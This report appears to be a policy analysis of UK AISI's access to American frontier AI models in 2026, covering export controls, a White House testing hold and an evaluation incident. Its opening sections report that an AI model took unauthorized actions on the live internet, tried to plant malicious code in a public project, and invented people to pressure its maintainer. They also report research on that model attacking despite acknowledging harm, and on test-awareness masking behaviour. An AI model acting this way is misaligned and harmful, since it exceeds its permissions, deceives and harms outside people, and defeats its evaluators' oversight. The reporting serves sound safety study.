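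In ten of the runs, a model took unauthorized actions on the live internet. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. The institute found no evidence of real harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

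The institute described the overwhelming majority of the runs as normal, which is true of the exercise as a whole but less so of Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs, or about one in five. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was one in 35.

Nobody had told the models to deceive anyone, but the institute had not told them to leave outsiders alone either, because it assumed their training made that instruction unnecessary. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also made the task appear unsolvable by the intended route. The mistake explains only part of the behaviour, because Mythos 5 behaved the same way in some runs with the correct instructions.

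The activity lasted about three days. On 28 July the institute's general security monitoring detected traffic leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff shut down every run within an hour of the alert. The institute had no system for monitoring the tests in real time, and it admitted that it had been too slow to reconsider open internet access as models became more capable.

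UK AISI paused its most dangerous cyber tests and informed GitHub, which hosts the software project. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), dated 1 October, reports that it had since tightened control of internet access, introduced live monitoring and changed how it designs tests, with help from the NCSC. It then resumed most of its testing. During the pause, it had continued other work, including testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release.

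Other testers can also lose control of a model this way. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three other incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems from a third party's test environment. The company had disclosed them on 30 July. In those cases a configuration error had given the models internet access, whereas the British had switched it on deliberately. Still, an accident has wider consequences when a state is running the test. The British government was operating an American company's product, with its safeguards off, when the product targeted members of the public. An American official who wanted to limit foreign testing could reasonably cite the episode.

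### The accounts of October 2026

The institute and Anthropic published separate investigations on 23 October. They had exchanged findings during the investigations, under terms that let a few researchers on each side read the complete transcripts and a larger group read redacted versions. Both planned for METR, an independent evaluation organisation, to review the case.

The British team wanted to know whether Mythos 5 had sincerely believed its targets were part of the exercise. A model on a long task periodically summarises its earlier work and continues from the summary. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) took the summary from just before the attack, added evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test, and let the model continue in a simulation without internet access. Separately, they asked it directly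 whether an attack would be in scope and whether it would hurt anyone.

With about four additions to the summary, Mythos 5 usually wrote that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it still attacked in every observed run, even with 16 additions. When the researchers also inserted a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs. Järviniemi and colleagues think a likely explanation is "motivated reasoning", meaning that the model accepted convenient reasons to believe its plan was acceptable. For example, it often concluded that the maintainer must be an AI agent because the project contained a settings file for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants.

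Five of the six other models the researchers compared also frequently attacked in situations where their answers to a direct question indicated that an attack would harm real people. This result depends partly on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between answers and conduct in just three models, all from Anthropic. They excluded GPT-6 Astra from this part of the study because it recognised the simulation too often for its behaviour to be informative.

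Anthropic judged the behaviour severe, according to Arghire's *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (2026). In August it had already named motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task among the causes. The newer models behaved better, but the two organisations disagreed about whether this was because training had improved or because the models had become better at noticing a test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that noticing the test accounts for some of the improvement in Opus 5.5, which did not attack at all.

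The British researchers could say little about the causes. They suggested that Mythos 5's training might carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but said that testing this would require detailed information about the training, which the institute does not receive.

### Whether dependence makes the institute a soft tester

An evaluator that needs a company's permission for its next test has a motive to go easy on the company in the current one. Without making a threat, the company could offer fewer days next time, or a version with the filters left on, and the institute would have no means of objecting. Personal ties add to the suspicion, since many of the staff came from the companies whose models they test. Hogarth was an early investor in Anthropic, although he sold his stake after joining.

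The institute appears willing to publish critical findings. According to The Star, it has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. In July 2026 it reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. In September, soon after OpenAI gave it early access to GPT-6 Astra, it announced that in simulations the model carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than OpenAI's earlier models. In October it publicly suggested that the improvement in Anthropic's newest model might have a less flattering explanation than better training, a suggestion it could have left out if it mainly wanted to keep Anthropic happy.

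Companies also have some reason to tolerate harsh findings, because approval from a tester known to be lenient would be worth little to them. This incentive is limited, since each developer might still prefer an institute that is strict with its competitors and lenient with its own products.

Withholding findings would be a stronger form of bias, and the published record is much less useful for detecting it. The institute keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain government agencies and companies. Outsiders therefore cannot compare what the institute found with what it published, or tell whether it treats cooperative companies more leniently than difficult ones.

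Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, makes a different criticism, quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. He says an institute that has to wait for companies to volunteer their models "has no teeth", however frank it is about the ones it sees. He was responding to Anthropic's release of Mythos 5.1 in September 2026. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time the company had left the institute out of its pre-release testing. The institute included Mythos 5.1 in its October study, after the model's release.

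## The June 2026 US export order on Anthropic's models

The UK institute's voluntary agreements worked only while the US government let American companies show new models to foreigners. In June 2026, the Commerce Department took control of foreign access to Anthropic's two most capable models for 18 days, although the government did not own the company and Congress had passed no new law.

### The executive order of 2 June

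Ten days before the export order, President Trump signed a much milder executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). The signed order gave federal agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".

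The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer could ask the government whether a model it was building passed the threshold. If the model did, the developer could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", organisations that receive the model before everyone else. The developer and the government would choose those partners together to strengthen the cyber security of critical infrastructure.

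The order does not mention foreign evaluators. If the UK institute counted as a trusted partner, it would get access after the American agencies under the framework. Otherwise, it would have to rely on whatever separate arrangement the developer was willing to make.

Foreign governments also cannot see the threshold. RUSI contrasts this with the European Union, where the AI Office's legal powers to request information from developers and evaluate their models are public. The law firm Ropes & Gray notes that even developers may not know in advance whether a model qualifies, and that the order gave the decision to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body such as NIST. The firm also expects that developers outside the United States may hesitate to submit their models to a US intelligence agency, much as an American official might worry about British testers.

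Developers had some success softening the order. The government's 30 days had reportedly been 90 until companies lobbied against it, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The order also states that its section on frontier models does not authorise a mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model. An early analysis by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, called the American position "comparatively light-touch".

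That disclaimer limits only the section that creates the new framework, and a later clause preserves every department's existing legal powers. Those already included the Commerce Department's power to require export licences.

### From launch to restored service

On 9 June, Anthropic launched Fable 5, a version of Mythos 5 with additional safeguards, intended for the general public. Mythos 5 itself was available only to a restricted group. Before the launch, the US government, the UK institute and several private organisations had helped Anthropic's staff attack Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours in total, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None of them had found a universal jailbreak.

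Another company, which press reports identified as Amazon, then told the administration that it had found a way past the safeguards. An official quoted in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* said the administration tried to get Anthropic to pause the release and turned to export controls when that failed.

The letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, reached Anthropic at 5:21pm Washington time on Friday 12 June. It required a licence from his department before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could access either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not quickly build a way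 to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

Anthropic executives met Commerce officials in Washington the following Monday, without result. On 18 June four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions in a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). They asked what evidence the department had, whether it had tested rival models against the same standard, and who would decide when to restore access.

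Lutnick first relaxed the order on 26 June. In a second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign staff. He kept the export controls on Fable 5 and reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Anthropic described the recipients as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure.

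Access to Mythos 5 no longer depended on nationality. A British citizen working for an approved American company could now use the model, but one working for the British government still needed a licence. The Commerce Department had effectively chosen Anthropic's customers for Mythos 5, a decision one would expect an owner to make.

Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. According to Chatham House, Anthropic said it was coordinating with the US government to extend Mythos 5 to a wider group, including international partners. The government therefore still had some influence over who received the stronger model, which may be why S&P Global (2026) described the reversal as partial.

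OpenAI faced a similar restriction in late June, through a government request rather than an order. It initially released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI called this a short-term step while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process for future releases.

### The case for the order and the case against it

Lutnick did not explain in his letter why the restrictions were necessary. He indicated a fear that the models could reach intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, according to Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026). Officials told reporters they worried that someone could jailbreak Fable 5 and gain the more powerful hacking abilities of Mythos 5. The official who spoke to Axios said the model had to stay locked down until the government had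 strengthened its national security systems, which might take a few weeks.

There was a serious argument for a short delay, which would give defenders time to fix their systems. The British tests of Mythos Preview had shown that a model could already take over a simulated company network. If a public model has comparable abilities, its safeguards are the main barrier to attackers using them, and Anthropic itself expected someone to find a universal jailbreak eventually.

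A ban on all foreigners was also harder to evade than a ban on users in hostile countries, which a Chinese or Russian intelligence service could get around by opening an account through a friendly country. Under the full ban it could still use an American account, but officials would have had fewer accounts to worry about.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, defended the order before a House committee in July. Asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive had warned the White House, he said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. He named CAISI, the American institute, as the part of the department that makes such assessments. S&P Global's account of the hearing includes no results from the evaluation.

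Anthropic considered the evidence weak. It said the government had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow technique, which amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix the flaws. The demonstration it reviewed found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which Anthropic said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to every company would essentially stop new releases. It accepted, however, that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

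Anthropic had a commercial interest in playing down the problem. But more than 80 cyber security leaders, including staff of Nvidia and Adobe, also asked the government to drop the restrictions, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. They argued that the ban was slowing work to find and patch flaws, and that Anthropic's models were only a small advance on rivals such as the freely available Chinese model Kimi 2.7.

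Anthropic and the administration were partly arguing about different risks. Anthropic's evidence concerned what this jailbreak had done, while the administration worried about what a better one might do. The government could have been right to want more time even if the demonstration was as trivial as Anthropic described. Outsiders cannot settle the matter without the government's evaluation.

The other suspicion was that the administration wanted to punish Anthropic. The Economist's *Australia locked out of Anthropic’s most advanced AI models* suggested that export controls were a convenient way to target the company and that foreigners might be "collateral damage". The Pentagon had already designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Who pulls the plug?*, a federal judge had blocked enforcement of the Pentagon's directive, finding that the government's measures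 looked designed to punish the company. The day after the export order, Pentagon head Pete Hegseth boasted online about throwing Anthropic out of the building.

The most plausible reading is that the administration was worried about the cyber abilities of several new models and was more willing to use its harshest measure against a company it disliked. A grudge against Anthropic does not explain why officials also pressured OpenAI, with which they had no comparable quarrel. OpenAI complied with a request, whereas Anthropic had apparently refused one.

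There is more than one possible explanation for why the order ended. It lasted about as long as the official had predicted it would take to strengthen government systems. But in his letter of 26 June, Lutnick credited Anthropic with committing to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases, which looks like the result of a negotiation. Axios could not establish how the original jailbreak was dealt with.

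### How using a model became an export

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, in which the department's Bureau of Industry and Security privately tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The bureau does not have to publish the letter or apply the same rule to the company's competitors. Kessler told Congress that such a letter, unlike an ordinary licence application, does not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments.

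*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes the two powers the letter relied on. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation allows the bureau to require a licence when an item poses an unacceptable risk of being diverted to military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown finds some public evidence of that risk in the models' reported hacking abilities, but no precedent for using the regulation to control access by every foreigner in every country.

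Either power could apply only if the export rules covered the model. A rule that the Biden administration issued in January 2025, and the Trump administration later abandoned, would have controlled model weights but not models as such. The law defines controlled "technology" as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item, and Lutnick's letter did not identify that item.

Letting someone use the model also had to count as exporting it, and this was the most disputed step. When a customer in London uses Fable 5, their prompt travels over the internet to a server running the model, and the server sends back an answer. The customer never receives the weights, the architecture or the source code.

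The bureau had previously treated this kind of remote use as a service. In three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it concluded that using software over the internet is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Congress was also considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the bureau power over remote access. The bill would be largely unnecessary if the bureau already had that power.

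Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's home country. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the bureau explained in 2016 that merely potential access to technology does not count as a release.

According to the essay, the Commerce Department might reply that access could leak some of the technology even though the weights never move. Anyone with enough access can send a model a huge number of questions and train another model on the answers, a process called distillation. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of copying its models' abilities this way.

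That is a reasonable policy argument, but the existing rules count against it. They exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, from deemed exports, even though engineers can sometimes laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. If that possibility does not make object code a controlled release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make a chatbot's answers one.

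The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested that some individual answers would instead count as controlled technology because they contain information needed to build a controlled item. This would avoid the problem of release, since the user plainly receives the answer. But Lutnick had restricted the models themselves rather than particular answers. Anthropic might also have relied on an exception for software that is already widely available to the public.

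If the reasoning in the June letter is right, every black-box test by a foreign evaluator is an export, and the US government can require a licence for it. In such a test, an official uses the model remotely, as a customer does. Under the bureau's older view, the UK institute could do this without an export licence because the weights stayed with the developer.

Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, challenged the order in a federal court in Washington on 23 June. It had built its platform on Fable 5 and asked the judge to set the order aside, according to The Next Web (2026). The complaint argues that the government exceeded its powers under the export control act, among other laws, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). No reported ruling has settled the question. Lutnick withdrew the order a week after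 Legion sued, which removed most of what the company wanted a judge to undo.

The order worked despite its doubtful legal basis. Anthropic disagreed with it but complied the same evening, because refusing would have risked prosecution while a court considered the matter. At the July hearing, Kessler said companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary path in the executive order. When the White House asked developers in September to hold new models back from British testers, it did not need to send another letter like Lutnick's.

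### What happened to British access

On 16 June a minister told the House of Lords that the UK institute was one of only a handful of organisations with access to Mythos and Fable before their release, according to Parallel Parliament. The order therefore came too late to prevent pre-deployment tests of them, but it could still interrupt any follow-up work, and it made the institute's access to the next model much less certain.

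The institute probably lost access to both models between 12 and 30 June, though there is no clear public account. The licence requirement covered foreign governments as well as companies and individuals, and Anthropic responded by switching the models off for all users. The exemption of 26 June went to American organisations. The Commerce Department could have licensed the institute separately, but there is no report that it did. Just after the order ended, Chatham House wrote that the order had restricted access for foreign AI safety institutes, among others. By late July the institute was running Mythos 5 again, in the tests that led to that month's incident.

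Keir Starmer, the British prime minister, wanted an exemption for British nationals and companies, and Downing Street officials contacted people across the US administration over the weekend of 13 and 14 June to seek one. One person with knowledge of the talks confirmed the effort to Ingham (2026), in *Cut off from the world's most powerful AI, Britain leans on Trump*. A US official told the New York Post that exempting any country, even a close ally, would be "completely illogical", according to the excerpt in Awesome Capital's *Trump officials won’t let G7 access Anthropic’s most advanced AI models* (2026). A source close to Trump told the Telegraph that Britain had "zero chance".

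Both sources were anonymous, and Washington does not seem to have announced a formal refusal, but their accounts agree with each other and with what followed. Britain received no special treatment, and the restrictions ended for every country at once, as administration officials had indicated in City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*.

City AM mentions reports that the original aim was to make Anthropic withdraw the models completely while officials assessed them. If so, the refusal is easier to understand, because an exemption for a country of nearly 70 million people would have put the models back into wide use. That objection applies much less to a single government institute with vetted staff, and the list of 26 June shows that the Commerce Department could approve named organisations. The reports of Starmer's request do not mention a separate request for the institute,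 so it is unclear whether Washington considered that narrower option.

### Reactions in other countries

Allied governments mostly responded by raising concerns about their dependence on American AI. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, complained that another country's decision had cut everyone in Britain off from the most advanced AI, and called for more capability at home. Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, was more forgiving, saying that nobody had done anything wrong but that it would be wrong not to learn from the episode and diversify, according to Fortune's *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI* (2026).

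The European Union had particular reason to be annoyed. Anthropic had offered it access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, and the export order ended that access within days. Even a perfect agreement with the company would not have protected the EU's access from the order.

The G7 met in Evian, France, during the ban. President Emmanuel Macron led talks there with other leaders and AI executives about giving allies access through "trusted partners", according to Bloomberg Law's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026). A source quoted in The Nightly's *Donald Trump and G7 leaders discuss AI access deal for trusted allies* said these partners could be countries or companies. The executive order of 2 June had used "trusted partners" for organisations that developers and the US government would choose together, so European leaders were in effect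 asking to be included among them.

The leaders left without an agreement. RUSI judged the outcome inconclusive and reported that they had not discussed the export order itself. The White House and Anthropic were doing more concrete work together on a way to assess how serious a flaw in a model is.

Singapore's government was asked in parliament on 7 July how it would protect its access to frontier models from further American restrictions. The country's digital ministry said such access was helpful for specific uses such as advanced research (MDDI, 2026). This response was noticeably calmer than Narayan's, though Fable 5 had been available again for almost a week by then.

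The national AI safety institutes discussed the episode at a meeting in Seoul. Kim Myuhng-joo, the head of South Korea's institute, said the American restrictions had unsettled them (Yoo, 2026, *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says*). Delegates called for earlier access to relevant US government information before Washington took similar action again. Kim also said there was growing concern that tighter American and Chinese controls could leave other countries at a strategic disadvantage.

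The delegates asked only for advance warning, which would let an institute finish urgent tests or prepare its government for a gap in access. A warning would not stop the United States from cutting off access, though a binding guarantee between governments might. Advance warning would also require American officials to tell foreigners about a suspected weakness in a model before dealing with it, when they probably most want to keep it secret.

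## The White House hold on British testing in September 2026

Two months after the export order ended, Anthropic launched its next pair of models without including the UK institute in testing of the stronger one. Later in September, Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from the institute until American officials had tested them. By 12 October, a British minister was saying early access would continue. The US government put almost none of this on the record, so the best evidence comes from unnamed officials, British statements and model release dates.

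### Mythos 5.1 and the British testers

Anthropic offered its new model in two versions in early September. According to TechSpot, Fable 5.1 was for general use, with safeguards that block some high-risk work in cyber security and science. Mythos 5.1 was the same model with fewer restrictions, reserved for approved organisations. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, quoted the company's announcement that only "a set of US organisations" could use it. Anthropic added that it was working with the US government to extend access to more domestic and international partners.

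Organisations could apply through two programmes, one for defensive security professionals and one for the life sciences. Anthropic said it had developed the second with the US government. ITPro, citing the Financial Times, reported that the company had given access to American organisations similar to the institute. An organisation's nationality therefore seems to have mattered more than the kind of work it did.

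The institute could presumably still use Fable 5.1 as an ordinary customer. Its staff would have learned how well the safeguards held up, but much less about what the model could do once somebody got past them, which was mostly what British cyber defenders needed to know.

British officials played the matter down in public. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, acknowledged that the institute had not received the model but said it kept "strong relationships with all frontier AI developers", according to *White House tells AI giants to hold models back* (Koopman, 2026). He pointed out that it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. The Cabinet Office said the institute still worked closely with its industry partners, including Anthropic.

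OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, two days after Mythos 5.1 came out, and rated Astra's cyber capability "critical". De Zoete's example was a good one because two American developers had released models with very strong hacking abilities in the same week, and only OpenAI had given Britain early access. If the White House already had a firm rule against early British testing, American agencies may have finished with Astra in time, or officials may not yet have been applying the rule to everyone.

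Anthropic may also have had its own reason to hesitate, since it would have been handing over a successor to Mythos 5 with relaxed safeguards while the institute's most dangerous cyber tests were paused. The institute had paused those tests after the July incident with Mythos 5, and did not announce until 1 October that most of its testing had resumed. This is a guess. Anthropic did not give this reason in its announcement, and the pause did not stop the institute from testing Astra.

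### How well documented the request is

On 24 September, Politico attributed the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House office that coordinates cyber security policy. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) describes Politico's sources as a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official. Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026) reports that a British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day. Both companies refused to comment, and the White House did not respond to reporters.

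At least one official from each government described the request, all anonymously. Their accounts are decent evidence that the White House made a request, but much weaker evidence of exactly what it wanted. It is unclear whether White House officials put the request in writing, set a time limit, or meant to exclude other foreign evaluators too.

Most reports say the White House "asked" for the hold. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, describes an order, but there is no sign of a legal one. By contrast, a letter the Commerce Department sent Anthropic in June cited export law and threatened penalties. The cyber director's office does not issue export licences, and none of the accounts of the September hold mentions a penalty for refusing.

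The date of the request is also uncertain. Butcher reports that it prompted Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.1. The Russian newspaper Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026) reports the same and dates the American decision to late September. But Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, and the press was reporting the institute's exclusion by the 9th. Officials may have made the request in August or earlier, with Politico learning of it weeks later. Or Anthropic may have withheld the model first, and later reports combined two separate events. Koopman writes more cautiously that Anthropic "appears" to have followed the request.

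It is also unclear which models were withheld. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, connected the request to three models released on 22 September: Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly therefore counted Opus 5.5 as the second model in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit. Neither company confirmed this, and Stan and Koopman name only Mythos 5.1 as a model that the institute did not receive. All three newer models were also public by the time Politico published, so a request to withhold them from testers would have made sense only if officials had made it before 22 September.

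The first report that the White House had changed its mind came seventeen days after Politico's story. The hold itself may have lasted longer, since that report came nearly six weeks after the launch of Mythos 5.1.

### Why Washington wanted to test first

The senior official gave Politico two reasons. The first was that "they're American companies", and the official added that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. The second was that the White House wanted US systems to be secure before developers shared the models with partners.

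The first reason has some support in the 2023 Bletchley statement, in which governments accepted a role in testing models developed in their own countries. This justifies early access for American agencies, but it does not explain why British testers should wait for them to finish. In 2024 the two institutes tested the same models at around the same time, and in June 2026 both governments helped attack Fable 5's safeguards before launch. The claim about "every" new model is therefore hard to accept unless the policy was only a few weeks old or had previously meant only that Americans should be included, not that they should go first.

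The security reason is stronger because a model that is good at hacking can search the code of a widely used program and find a flaw that the program's maker does not know about. Until the maker writes a fix and everyone who runs the program installs it, anyone else who finds the flaw can use it to break in. A government that gets the model first can search the software it depends on and fix the flaws it finds before others start looking. A large agency might need weeks to do this, and in June an American official used roughly that estimate to defend the export order.

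British testing could add to the danger during those weeks. The institute's staff often run models with the cyber filters off, and they could find flaws in software that American agencies also use. The institute shares its findings with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ, an agency that also breaks into foreign computers. A leak or an accident is easier to imagine than Britain using the findings against the United States, which is far-fetched. The July incident was an accident of this kind, although it is not among the reasons attributed to American officials.

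Anthropic's release plan weakens the argument. The company put Fable 5.1 on general sale at about the same time as it withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute. Since the two share an underlying model, a hostile government could start trying to break through Fable's safeguards immediately. Withholding Mythos therefore protected American networks only against misuse, theft or mistakes at the institute.

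Theft from the developers may be a bigger risk. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's former chief scientist, told the Guardian that AI companies' security would not stop an adversarial country from stealing their models (Butcher). Irving is not a neutral judge of whether the institute should have access, but delaying British testers would not fix the weakness he described.

Britain also needs time to fix its systems. In October the British government reported that two pilot projects had used frontier AI to find more than 1,000 possible weak spots, and set up a task force to protect its systems from AI-driven attacks. If a few weeks' notice matters to American agencies, it matters to British ones too. The two countries use much of the same software, so a flaw that one reports to the maker can be fixed for both.

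The order in which Mythos 5.1 became available is harder to defend than the principle of an American review. Anthropic released the model to approved American organisations while the British government's testers were still waiting for access. Securing US government systems first would justify a short delay for everyone else, but it would not justify putting private American organisations ahead of an allied state. To defend that decision, officials would have to argue that American infrastructure also needed protection and that Britain could wait.

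President Trump has suggested a more political motive. According to Kommersant, he said that "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models. If such interference was the real concern, an American security review would not have settled it, and the hold would probably have lasted longer than it did.

### Why two private companies went along

The White House had made a similar request in June, when the cyber director's office and one other White House office asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed, while Anthropic reportedly refused a request that month and then received the export order. Any developer considering a request in September would have known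 what happened to both companies.

Anthropic also needed the government's goodwill to sell its strongest model. It had needed official approval to restore Mythos 5 in June, and in September it was still working with the government on who else could have the successor. In July, Constantin (2026) argued in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. While Anthropic was waiting for permission to add customers, it had little reason to dispute a hold on unpaid testing by a foreign government.

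The developers also had a stake in the success of the American testing framework, because they had helped to shape it and had won a concession. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reviewed a draft during the summer and sent back joint comments. They wanted to keep running A/B tests, which compare versions of a product on different groups of users, without government interference while a model was in development. The White House reportedly accepted this.

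Britain could do little to counter this, because turning the institute away broke no law. American agencies could still examine the models, and the delay might be short. According to Kommersant, citing Politico, the companies did not object.

The two companies seem not to have resisted. They remained privately owned and had worked with the institute for years, but an informal request from their home government was apparently enough to outweigh that. This matters for foreign access more widely because disagreements between a company and its government show which of them controls that access.

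### The October reversal

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision and that developers could again give Britain early access. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters summary carried by the Straits Times, reported that representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic had not immediately responded to questions. According to Butcher, the decision also covered Google DeepMind, which the September reports had not mentioned.

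Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, confirmed the news in London the next day. He said Britain had worked closely with the United States to keep its access and that he was "very confident" it would be able to test the latest models, according to Stan (2026), in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*. The US government, which had granted the access, said nothing, so the only confirmation came from the British government, which had an interest in presenting the result as a success.

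The terms are unclear. Stan says the change reverses a move that had put White House checks first, so British and American tests may be able to run in parallel again. But Narayan did not say whether the institute would get versions with the safeguards off, or how many days before release it would receive a model. The announcement would allow access as late as the day before launch, which would be nearly useless.

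The Telegraph credited behind-the-scenes lobbying by Narayan with persuading the White House to relent. Narayan gave some of the credit to a recent AI summit associated with King Charles, which had brought ministers and technology executives together. British lobbying had failed in June, when Britain sought an exemption for all its citizens and companies. Access for one government institute was a much smaller request, which probably made it easier to grant.

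The timing may also have had little to do with Britain. Officials had said the hold would last until the US government completed its own tests, and American agencies may have finished testing the affected models by October. This would explain why developers could share those models, but not why the British government and the press described a change of policy.

Reuters saw a softer American attitude to international safety work, noting that two days before the Telegraph's report, Trump's new AI task force had said developers must report security incidents involving their models. Butcher's account suggests a different explanation, since Trump had also recently presided over the signing of an accord under which AI companies would regulate themselves. The reversal fits both explanations, because a government would let the British take part if it wanted more safety testing or if it preferred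 to leave such decisions to the companies.

The White House kept its hold on American testing afterwards. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the American institute, by then renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The arrangement raised concerns about the centre's independence. If Washington again required American testers to finish first, an office that directed them could also decide how long foreign evaluators waited.

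When Bloomberg pressed Narayan on whether the access would last, he made no promise and replied that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". His government was already seeking new legal powers over AI companies, but a British law could not by itself make the White House drop its objections.

### British access since the reversal

The institute has certainly tested models from both companies since September, but the table shows much less evidence that it tested them before release.

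| Model | Released in 2026 | Evidence of British testing | Tested before release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | Study published on 23 October | No |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | De Zoete's statement; cyber report of 1 December | Yes |
| Opus 5.5 | 22 September | Study published on 23 October | Unclear |
| Mythos 5.2 | 9 November | None confirmed | Unclear |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | Cyber report of 1 December | Unclear |

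The institute's October study, a follow-up to the July incident, appeared 11 days after Narayan's speech. Such research takes time, so the institute may have received Mythos 5.1 before the reversal became public. The White House's September request, whatever its terms, had not stopped the institute and Anthropic from exchanging findings on models already in use.

AISI's December report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), is better evidence of how deep British access now goes. It describes tests of both Astra models and the older GPT-5.6 Sol with their cyber safeguards disabled. OpenAI must have cooperated, and the White House presumably did not object.

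The test used a new cyber range called Zero Energy, a simulated company network. Designers of such ranges usually plant an attack path, but here they planted none. They built the network as a careful company would, working out the likely threats and reviewing the design for security. The models had to find and exploit an attack path on their own. Both Astra models solved the range, which the institute called its hardest to date.

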